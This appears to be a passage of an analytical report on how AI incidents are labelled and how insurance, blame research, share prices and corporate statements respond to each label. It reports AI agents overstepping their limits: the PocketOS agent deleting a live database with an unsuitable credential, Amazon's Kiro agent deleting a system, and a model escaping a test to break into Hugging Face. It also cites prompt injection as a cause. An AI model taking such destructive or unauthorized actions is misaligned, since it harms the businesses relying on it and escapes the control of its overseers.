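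Crane blames Cursor for failing to stop the agent and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. He also says PocketOS created the credential only to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it too easy to create a credential with more power than the job required.

Crane does not mention insurance, but Salangsang (2026) uses the incident in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* to show what can go wrong with a claim. He argues that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, so when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, there is no attacker and "possibly no trigger" for coverage.

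PocketOS could argue that Beazley's published wording covers the deletion. Beazley's definition of unauthorized access or use includes "the use of computer systems in an unauthorized manner", which does not require an unauthorized person. Nobody at PocketOS had allowed the agent to use a credential for web domains to delete a database. The insurer could reply that no security measure had failed, because PocketOS's own tool had used PocketOS's own credential and Railway's system had worked as designed.

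PocketOS could instead claim for a system failure, which requires no attacker. The insurer might say that the agent deleted the volume on purpose, so the interruption was not "unintentional". PocketOS would answer that only people's intentions count, as a company might argue under the SEC's rule. PocketOS would also have to show that the deletion interrupted a computer system, which should not be hard because its customers could not look up their bookings.

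Where the data was stored could be a bigger obstacle to payment than the cause named for the incident. Beazley's cover for a company's own losses applies only to computer systems that the company operates and either owns or leases, and Railway ran the servers that held the data. PocketOS might argue that it leased the space and operated the database itself. If that failed, it would need the cover for suppliers' outages, and would have to argue that executing a valid command had caused an unplanned interruption to Railway's systems.

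PocketOS's customers also had losses. If they sued PocketOS, its professional liability policy would be the natural one to cover the claim, because a client can claim that software failed even if no intruder was involved. Coverage would still depend on whether the insurer had excluded AI.

### Exclusions and endorsements in 2026

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under the ordinary wording. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers found in their property policies twenty years ago (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Insurers are now adding AI to their policy wording, mostly to exclude it from general liability cover and to include it in cyber cover.

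The important document for general liability is CG 40 47, an optional exclusion published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add it to a policy to exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a machine-learning model trained on data and able to create "content or responses" (text reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work.

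The words "arising out of" make the exclusion very broad. If the stove agent's maker has a policy with CG 40 47, it probably isn't covered for the fire, whether the model malfunctioned, chose to light the stove or followed a hacker's hidden instructions. It would still be covered if the hacker had bypassed the model and sent the command directly. The insurer and the maker would therefore argue over whether AI was involved, and the difference between an attack and a malfunction would matter much less.

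The word "responses" is also broad. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective goods. Few engineers would call that system generative AI, but an insurer could say that a "pass" is a response.

Insurers have adopted the exclusions quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted filings with state regulators. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the count does not show how many policies contain one. Trades Coverage also found no stand-alone product from state-regulated insurers that would restore the cover contractors had lost.

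Some exclusions in other lines of insurance go further. Salangsang cites a *Financial Times* report that large insurers had asked regulators to approve exclusions for D&O and E&O policies, including "absolute" ones that bar any claim resulting from the use of AI. Policyholder Pulse quotes wording from Hamilton Insurance Group that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Read literally, that wording could exclude a shareholder suit over a misleading statement because someone drafted the statement with a chatbot.

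Cyber insurers have more often confirmed that they cover AI. In March 2024, Coalition added an endorsement (a policy amendment) that extended "security failure" to events in which AI causes a system's security to fail (Coalition, 2024). Coalition says its standard policy now includes AI-specific events. An endorsement like this would have strengthened PocketOS's case, though PocketOS would still have had to show that security failed.

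Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists eight AI-related situations in which the insurer offers cover. In one, an attacker steals data by feeding hidden instructions to an AI tool, and in another, a company's AI customer-service tool goes down. None of the eight involves a company's own working agent deleting the company's records.

Reuters asked insurers about AI agents in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Serene Davis of QBE said that losses remain covered if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new coverage. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI became able to carry out attacks by itself.

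QBE's answer is reassuring about hackers who use AI, but it applies only if there was a conventional cyber incident, a condition that a company in PocketOS's position would struggle to meet. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may also classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla AI, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker. He sells AI-specific cover, so he has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the reporters also describe it themselves.

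Insurers also worry that one model could fail at thousands of companies at once. Salangsang quotes an Aon executive as saying the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers already exclude such events, so a company insured against its own agent's mistake could lose that cover if many other companies' agents made the same mistake at the same time.

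Few of these wordings have been tested in a dispute. Willis found in June 2026 that AI was not yet a separate driver of cyber claims, although it was making existing threats worse.

### A $10 million outage under each label

The following figures are illustrative. A retailer's online store is down for 40 hours and loses $250,000 an hour, for a total of $10 million. Its cyber policy has a $5 million limit, a $1 million sublimit for system failures, a $500,000 sublimit for losses caused by AI and a 10-hour waiting period. The sublimits are part of the $5 million, and there is no retention.

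The insurer does not count the first 10 hours, which leaves $7.5 million. That exceeds every cap, so the caps determine the payment.

| Label | How the insurer classifies the loss | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack: a hacker used a stolen password | Security failure | $5 million | $5 million |
| Malfunction: an update crashed the store | System failure | $1 million | $9 million |
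| Human error: an engineer shut down the wrong server | System failure | $1 million | $9 million |
| Autonomous model action: the retailer's agent deleted the database | AI loss | $500,000 | $9.5 million |
| Autonomous model action, if neither trigger is met | Not covered | $0 | $10 million |

The retailer can recover anything from nothing to $5 million for the same 40-hour outage, depending on the cause named. If the outage had lasted only eight hours, the retailer would have lost $2 million and recovered nothing, whatever cause was named, because the waiting period would not have ended.

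The agent's deletion might even count as a security failure, if the retailer persuades the insurer that the agent used the system "in an unauthorized manner". The retailer would then collect $5 million, unless the AI sublimit still applied. If the sublimit is worded to cap every loss "involving" AI, the retailer gets $500,000 whatever triggered the coverage.

An attack on the agent raises the same problem. If a stranger hid instructions in a customer's message and the agent followed them, the loss would be both a security failure and a loss caused by AI. The retailer would ask for $5 million and the insurer would offer $500,000. When a loss has combined causes, many US courts look for the predominant one, but they generally let the policy's wording override that rule. The word "solely" in an older policy form would hurt the retailer, because the engineer who gave the agent too much access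 was also a cause.

An insurer may also refuse to pay for an attack if poor security let the attacker in. In 2015, Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital group, to recover the $4.1 million it had paid to fund a data-breach settlement. The insurer said Cottage had failed to maintain the security practices it described when it applied for the policy. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the policy's exclusion for such failures applied.

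### Describing the loss truthfully

The $4 million difference between an attack and a malfunction gives the retailer a reason to call the incident a cyberattack, but the retailer must describe the loss truthfully. US policies commonly allow the insurer to refuse cover if the policyholder intentionally misrepresents an important fact. Section 550 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to support an insurance claim with a statement that one knows to be false or misleading about a material fact.

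The retailer may still argue for the classification with the largest payout. It can give the insurer the agent's logs and say that the events were a security failure or, if not, a system failure, but it may not hide the logs and report an unknown intruder. It also doesn't have to be certain of the cause when it first notifies the insurer. Beazley asks for notice "as soon as practicable" but allows up to six months after the policy period ends for proof of the loss, and its cover for lost income includes the cost of investigating the cause.

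English law is more lenient about a lie that turns out not to affect whether the claim is valid. In *Versloot Dredging v. HDI Gerling* (2016), a ship's engine room flooded, and the owners falsely told their insurers that the crew had ignored an alarm because they thought rough weather had set it off. The UK Supreme Court held that the insurers still had to pay, because the policy covered the flooding whether or not the story was true. The retailer could not count on the same result if it invented a hacker, because blaming a hacker would increase the payout under its policy by $4 million.

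## How the public and investors assign blame under each label

Customers and shareholders usually react to an incident long before a court or insurer does, and they have no statute or insurance policy to follow when deciding whom to blame. Their reaction depends partly on what they think caused the incident. Researchers have studied this by running experiments with ordinary people and analyzing share prices, but very little of this research covers companies that build AI.

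### Coombs's three kinds of crisis

W. Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, developed situational crisis communication theory to help organizations decide what to say when something goes wrong. The theory starts from the idea that "people attribute causes to events" (Coombs, *How Theory Informs Practice*, 2013). The more responsible an organization seems, the more its reputation suffers and the more it must do to repair the damage.

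The theory sorts crises into three clusters. In the victim cluster, the organization seems to have been harmed too, as in a natural disaster or when an outsider tampers with its products. The accidental cluster covers events the organization did not intend and could hardly control, such as a product recall after a technical fault. In the preventable cluster, people think the organization could have avoided the harm, whether it came from deliberate misconduct or from human error that led to an accident or recall.

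Coombs devised these clusters before companies used AI agents, so the placements below apply his theory and are not his own.

| Cause label | Closest type of crisis | Likely cluster | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Product tampering | Victim | Evidence of poor security |
| Malfunction | Technical fault | Accidental | Evidence that staff ignored warnings |
| Human error or misuse | Human error | Preventable | Evidence that an outsider misused the system |
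| Autonomous model action | None that fits well | Accidental or preventable | Whether people see the model as a machine or as a kind of employee |

A company that calls an incident a "cyberattack" does not always get a victim's sympathy, even though the label looks like the best one for its reputation. If a poisoner opens sealed bottles in a shop, the maker has usually done what its customers expected. But after a data breach, the customers are victims too, and they had trusted the company to guard their records. The hackers who stole card numbers from Sonic's customers, for example, used a login with a weak password. Those customers might well put the breach in the preventable cluster, and if the company talked only about criminals, they might find it evasive as well as careless.

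Under Coombs's theory, people hold an organization more responsible for a crisis if it has had similar ones before, so a second cyberattack should get less sympathy than the first.

### Mistakes by algorithms and mistakes by people

People tend to judge a company less harshly when an algorithm made the mistake. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) tested this in eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail*. Participants read about a company whose error had harmed people, and either an algorithm or an employee had made the error. In several experiments, participants then rated the company on a seven-point scale, with higher scores being more favorable.

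| The error | Participants | Algorithm erred | Employee erred | Another kind of algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carmaker's defective cruise control | 251 | 4.59 | 4.17 | |
| An investment firm's losses | 372 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.74 (named "Charles") |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines | 310 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 4.21 (machine learning) |
| A university's misuse of test scores | 400, shared with the next row | 4.46 | 3.99 | |
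| A university's unfair ratings of applicants' personalities | | 3.76 | 4.28 | |

In every row but the last, the company did better when a plain algorithm was at fault, by about 0.25 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Another experiment measured behavior by letting 157 participants donate some of their 150-cent payment to charity through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

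The researchers attribute this to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm than in a person. In the cruise-control experiment, participants thought the algorithm was less able than an employee to form intentions and act, and therefore less responsible for the harm. This also explains why the advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a human name or could learn from data. The advantage reversed when the task was to judge people's personalities.

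Today's AI agents learn from data, converse and usually have names, so they are closer to "Charles" than to a plain algorithm. A company that calls an incident a malfunction may therefore get some of the leniency people show toward machines, while one that says its model acted on its own may lose it. This is an inference, because the experiments predate ChatGPT and none of them involved an AI agent.

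Participants also did not fully accept that a machine was to blame. In the cruise-control experiment, those who had read that an algorithm made the mistake still gave an average rating of 4.22 out of 7 when asked whether the mistake's source was human. In *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary for marketers, the researchers advise companies to publicize any technological supervision of their algorithms, because consumers then react less negatively. OpenAI would have had difficulty following that advice after the Hugging Face intrusion, because it had not used its monitoring software on the tests.

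One AI failure can also make people expect failures from other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The story blamed an algorithm in half its versions and a person in the other half. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm or person was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations.

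The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 people and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. It was larger, at 0.55 standard deviations, in a study of 502 people who had all read the same error rate for such calculations. Participants thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and the gap closed when the researchers told them the algorithms differed widely.

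If the same is true of AI models, a developer that blames its model may make its rivals' models look dangerous too. OpenAI's statement that every major lab has identified the same problem could strengthen that impression. But Longoni and her colleagues mainly studied government services. These experiments also compared an algorithm's failure with a person's, so they do not measure how far trust in AI fell from its starting level.

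### Blame for AI agents

The algorithms in those experiments did an assigned job badly, whereas *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines an AI system that chose to do something illegal. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately from 0 to 100.

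| What happened in the story | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen the illegal method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. The gap in blame between the AI and the user was 0.96 standard deviations in the first story and a little under 0.5 in the other two.

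In another experiment, with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either ignored the results of its safety tests or not run the tests. When the AI chose to hack, participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. So people who accept that a model acted autonomously may excuse its user and still hold its developer responsible. But the developer was careless in both versions, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a careful developer whose model misbehaved.

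Participants also rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI without excusing anyone, whereas jurors who apportion fault have to divide a fixed total. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 mock jurors in the US each divide the fault for two accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

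The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the deploying company. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

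Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing the AI's share makes everyone else's grow even if people only scale up the remaining shares. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift toward the user or the victim in 27% of judgments. Some of those shifts may reflect people answering inconsistently, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI could not bear fault.

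In one of the scenarios, which resembles the PocketOS incident, an AI system deletes a business's data. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault and declined to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion", which is the response a company would want if it blamed its model.

The words used to describe an AI may affect blame less than what the AI did. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people read articles that described AI in either human-like or plainer language. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The human-like wording had little or no immediate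 effect on the rankings.

That result is some evidence against the warning in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". But the articles were general explainers that participants read in a single session. A headline about a model that "went rogue" might have a different effect on someone who knows nothing else about the incident. To measure the effect of a cause label, researchers would need to change only the label and keep the facts of the incident the same. None of these experiments did that for all four labels.

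### Share prices after breaches and IT failures

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved given the wider market, and subtract that from the actual movement. If the shares fall 3% on a day when the estimate was a 1% fall, the "abnormal return" is −2%. Researchers usually add up these returns over a few days around the announcement.

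Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied breaches of US public companies from 2005 to 2014, counting only those by malicious outsiders. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.76%, a loss of about $439 million for a company of average size in the sample. It was −1.12% if the attackers took Social Security numbers or financial information such as card details. Other attacks had no significant effect, so investors' reaction depended heavily on the kind of data taken, even though every incident was a cyberattack.

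Two of their other findings fit Coombs's theory. Share prices fell further if the company had already been attacked within the past year, and about six percentage points further if there was no evidence that its board paid attention to risk. Investors may therefore see an attack on a badly run company as preventable, but they may also just expect the company to be attacked again.

Some studies put the average fall in a company's share price after a cyberattack below 0.3% and others near 0.9%, while Martins and Moutinho, in *Stock-Term market impact of major cyber-attacks*, list several that found no significant effect. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, find that investors react more negatively when society expects the company to protect privacy. Insurers' shares can fall too. Across 53 major attacks from 2010 to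 2023, Martins and Moutinho found an average abnormal return of −0.59% over three days for the ten insurers most exposed to cyber risk.

There is much less evidence on IT failures without an attacker. An older study that Kamiya and colleagues cite covered 492 operational losses at banks and insurers from 1978 to 2003. On average, the companies' market value fell by more than the losses they reported. But business disruption and system failure accounted for fewer than ten of these events, so the result is weak evidence about outages.

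These studies therefore cannot show whether investors punish a malfunction more or less than a cyberattack. The two samples also come from different periods, and the older one covers only financial companies. A fair comparison would need attacks and malfunctions of similar severity at similar companies in the same years.

The evidence on AI incidents is even thinner. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21.04%, but for only five US firms, so one badly hit firm could account for much of the average. The firms were also banks and financial companies, not AI developers.

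### A capable product or an uncontrolled one

When an AI developer reports that its model acted autonomously, customers and investors have reason to see the product as both more capable and riskier. A model that finds an unknown software flaw, escapes from a test and breaks into another company has shown great skill. Companies buy AI agents to work through long tasks unsupervised, and persistence and ingenuity make an agent better at that. But a customer would have to let the same model into its own network, and it is much harder to show that a model will never take another harmful shortcut than to fix an ordinary bug and show that the fix works.

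Investors respond to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares that tend to rise with AI progress do especially well around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of 31 companies, finds that share prices reacted unevenly to news about AI agents and fell most sharply among the businesses the agents most threatened. Neither study measured how investors react when they learn of a model's abilities from a break-in it carried out.

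There is also no good estimate of how much it costs a developer to appear to have lost control of its AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) examines 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and finds that investors price some kinds of AI risk differently from others, but it does not measure reactions to particular incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings and leaves the link to share prices for future research.

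The Hugging Face intrusion cannot fill this gap, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July 2026. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded but earn most of their money from advertising, so an incident involving one of their models might barely affect the share price. Private funding rounds are a poor substitute for share prices because they can be months apart, and each round's price reflects everything investors have learned since the previous one.

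## Who gains from which label

A party that can guess how regulators, courts, insurers and customers will react to each cause label can also guess which label would cost it least. A simple model adds up the costs:

Cost of a label = disclosure cost + expected liability + reputational loss − insurance recovery + (chance of contradiction × penalty)

Disclosure cost is what a party spends on the notices, filings and investigations that the label triggers. Expected liability is the damages, fines and legal fees a party might have to pay, weighted by how likely each one is. It is negative for a party that expects to win more in court than it spends. Reputational loss is the business a party loses because customers or investors think worse of it. Insurance recovery is what the party's policies pay under that label.

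The last term is the expected cost of someone showing the label to be false. The chance of contradiction is the probability that this happens, which depends largely on who else holds evidence. The penalty is the extra cost if it does, such as a refused insurance claim or a fine for misleading investors. The model leaves out any loss that is the same under every label.

The model shows which label a party would like to be true. Whether the party can honestly use that label depends on the facts, but in the first days after an incident the known facts often fit several labels.

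### A worked example

The incident and figures here are illustrative. A hotel chain (the deployer) manages its bookings with an AI agent bought from a developer. The agent cancels 20,000 rooms that a tour operator (the affected party) had reserved for the summer. The tour operator spends $6 million on rooms elsewhere, and the hotel chain loses $5 million in sales.

Some evidence supports each label. That evening, a stranger had emailed the agent an instruction to "clear all holds". The developer had just updated the software that connects the agent to the booking system. In its recorded reasoning, the agent described cancellation as the quickest way to resolve some double bookings. An engineer at the hotel chain had let the agent cancel any number of rooms without having to ask anyone.

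The tour operator can sue the hotel chain under their contract, which excuses the hotel chain for events outside its control. The hotel chain can try to pass some of the bill on to the developer. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Human error" means the engineer's mistake.

| Party | Label | Disclosure | Liability | Reputation | Insurance | Chance × penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
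| Hotel chain | Cyberattack | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | 30% × 5.0 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Malfunction | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 10% × 3.0 = 0.3 | 1.5 |
| | Autonomous model action | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 10% × 3.0 = 0.3 | 3.0 |
| | Human error | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Developer | Cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 30% × 4.0 = 1.2 | 3.9 |
| | Malfunction | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 10% × 4.0 = 0.4 | 3.6 |
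| | Autonomous model action | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 10% × 4.0 = 0.4 | 7.9 |
| | Human error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% × 4.0 = 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Tour operator | Cyberattack | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 30% × 1.0 = 0.3 | −2.2 |
| | Malfunction | 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 10% × 1.0 = 0.1 | −2.7 |
| | Autonomous model action | 0.1 | −3.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 10% × 1.0 = 0.1 | −2.9 |
| | Human error | 0.1 | −3.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 10% × 1.0 = 0.1 | −3.7 |

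The hotel chain does best with "cyberattack", mainly because its policy pays much more for attacks than for accidents. The developer does best if everyone blames the hotel's engineer, which is the most expensive outcome for the hotel chain. The tour operator also does best with that label, because the hotel chain can hardly say that its own engineer was outside its control. The tour operator's totals are negative because the money it receives under each label doesn't cover the $6 million it spent.

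No party would choose "autonomous model action" as its first option. It is by far the worst label for the developer, whose other customers may wonder what their own agents will do. The $5 million reputational loss would be smaller if buyers took the incident as proof of a capable product. In California, neither company could use the label as a defense.

The hotel chain's preference depends on how likely its label is to be contradicted. At a 50% chance of contradiction, "cyberattack" would cost it $1.5 million, the same as "malfunction", and above 50% it would cost more. The hotel chain might therefore choose a different label if the tour operator could read the agent's email logs, even with the same law and insurance policy.

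### Disagreements inside one company

The hotel chain's own staff would also disagree about the label. Its insurance manager would want "cyberattack", which brings in $4 million. The lawyers defending the lawsuit would prefer "malfunction", which carries the lowest liability, and the staff who deal with regulators would want to avoid the $1 million cost of disclosing an attack. The engineer who set the permission would prefer anything to "human error", and may also write the first incident report.

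The insurance claim can hurt the hotel chain's defense in court. To collect the $4 million, the hotel chain has to tell its insurer that its security failed. The tour operator's lawyers can ask for a copy of that claim and quote it as evidence that the hotel chain could have prevented the cancellations. If the hotel chain tells the court that its security was sound, the insurer can quote that statement and offer the smaller payment for an accident.

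A company might try to give each audience whichever label helps the company with that audience. Its statements are then more likely to contradict each other, and anyone who obtains two of them can compare them.

### Keeping an incident quiet

A company can also avoid choosing a label by saying nothing, which does it little harm unless an outsider finds out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, looked for signs of such silence in 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They grouped the attacks by how they became public and measured the change in share price, adjusted for market movements.

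| How the news came out | Attacks | Return over the first three days | Return over the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company knew for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

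Only the falls in the second row were statistically significant. The hidden attacks also scored higher on a severity index, at 4.92 out of 10 against 4.32 for the disclosed ones, though that gap could be chance. Amir and his colleagues conclude that companies tend to disclose mild attacks and hide serious ones.

They explain this with a model in which a manager who says nothing avoids the fall in share price that disclosure would cause. But investors know that companies hide things, so they mark down the shares of silent companies a little. The manager gains from silence as long as this markdown is smaller than the fall would be.

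Amir and colleagues use the two average falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. They assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers will disclose, so the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the 3.56% fall for hidden attacks gives about 40%, which means managers disclose once investors think there is an estimated 40% chance that an attack has happened.

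The 40% is a rough figure because nobody can study the attacks that stayed secret, and some of the 3.56% fall may reflect investors punishing the silence itself. The data also predate the SEC's four-day rule, which makes silence riskier for listed companies. The study compares disclosure with silence, so it can't show that companies choose false causes.

Two other findings fit the idea that silence depends on the chance of getting caught. Companies that hid attacks had about 10 stock analysts following them on average, compared with 14 for those that disclosed. The companies that hid attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' summary of the study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the real reason is probably fear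 of lawsuits. The study's own table gives the companies' explanation some support, because investors generally seemed to agree when a company treated an attack as immaterial.

### The FCC's cyberattack of 2017

The best-documented false label of this kind came from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and did not involve AI. On the night of May 7, 2017, the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to file comments with the FCC supporting net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. About half an hour later, the FCC's online comment system began to fail. The next day, the FCC (2017) published a statement in which its chief information officer, David Bray, blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors" to flood the system with traffic.

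The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, rejected this explanation in August 2018. The FCC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) attributes the failure to a rush of Oliver's viewers combined with flaws in the system's design. Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018) reports that traffic rose by more than 3,100%, and that the increases coincided with Oliver tweeting the link and posting the episode on YouTube. Investigators found some suspicious traffic, but far too little to have slowed the system.

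The FCC also never acted as if it believed the label. According to the inspector general, it did not classify the event internally as a cybersecurity incident, follow its own procedures for one, or refer it to the federal team that handles such incidents. In the model's terms, the agency got the reputational benefit of the "cyberattack" label without the burden of disclosure.

The FCC then gave Congress misleading answers. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*, the FCC told two senators that the FBI had agreed the event was not a "significant cyber incident", which would explain why the FCC had not alerted the Department of Homeland Security. Two FBI employees told investigators that the bureau had not agreed to this.

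Calling the crash an attack cast the FCC as a victim, whereas attributing it to public interest would have made the agency look unprepared and drawn attention to how many people opposed its plans. Senator Ron Wyden called the attack story "convenient cover to ignore the voices of millions of people".

The investigation did not establish that anyone had this motive. The inspector general wrote that the FCC's account was "at best" the result of "a rush to judgment", which allows for a worse explanation but does not assert one. FCC chairman Ajit Pai said Bray had given him inaccurate information, and Pai denied letting it spread for political purposes. Investigators never interviewed Bray, according to a friend who spoke for him. Prosecutors considered whether officials had made false statements to Congress and declined to bring charges.

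The evidence of carelessness is stronger. The expert on the comment system and the FCC's chief of staff had both doubted that an attack had happened, and an adviser, Tony Summerlin, argued with Bray at the time over the words "deliberate attempts by external actors". Bray may have believed there was an attack, but he published the claim as the finding of "our analysis", and the inspector general found no substantive analysis behind it.

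### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

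Amazon replied publicly the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that AI's involvement was "a coincidence".

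The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. Amazon did not deny that the agent carried out the deletion, and the newspaper's source did not deny that engineers had given the agent too much freedom. They disagree about which of these to call the cause. Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo points out that no person made the error in this case, though it accepts that a person could have.

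Amazon's argument explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. An engineer with the same access might well have looked for a less drastic fix. The label "user error" is therefore accurate, but Amazon's statement does not fully support "not AI". The changes Amazon made afterward do fit its label, since they include requiring a second person to approve access to live systems.

Amazon also denied that a second AI-related event had affected its cloud business, calling the claim "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, it said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong in a system that customers don't use.

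Amazon blamed human error, as the model predicts a developer would. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and wanted 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. A developer that cites human error usually has to blame a customer, but here the user was Amazon's own engineer, so the label offended nobody outside the company. The interruption was also too small to bring many claims, so reputation was the main thing at stake.

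That makes a motive plausible but doesn't prove one. Amazon has blamed its own software when the evidence supported it, attributing a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software. It wrote an internal report on the December interruption but, according to TechRadar, never published it. No outside investigator has examined the incident, so nobody outside Amazon can check how the engineer's settings and the agent's decision combined.

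### xAI and the unauthorized modification

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed odd behavior by its chatbot Grok on an employee. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing text that tells a chatbot how to behave. It told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

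In May, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks on employees' changes and have staff monitor Grok at all hours.

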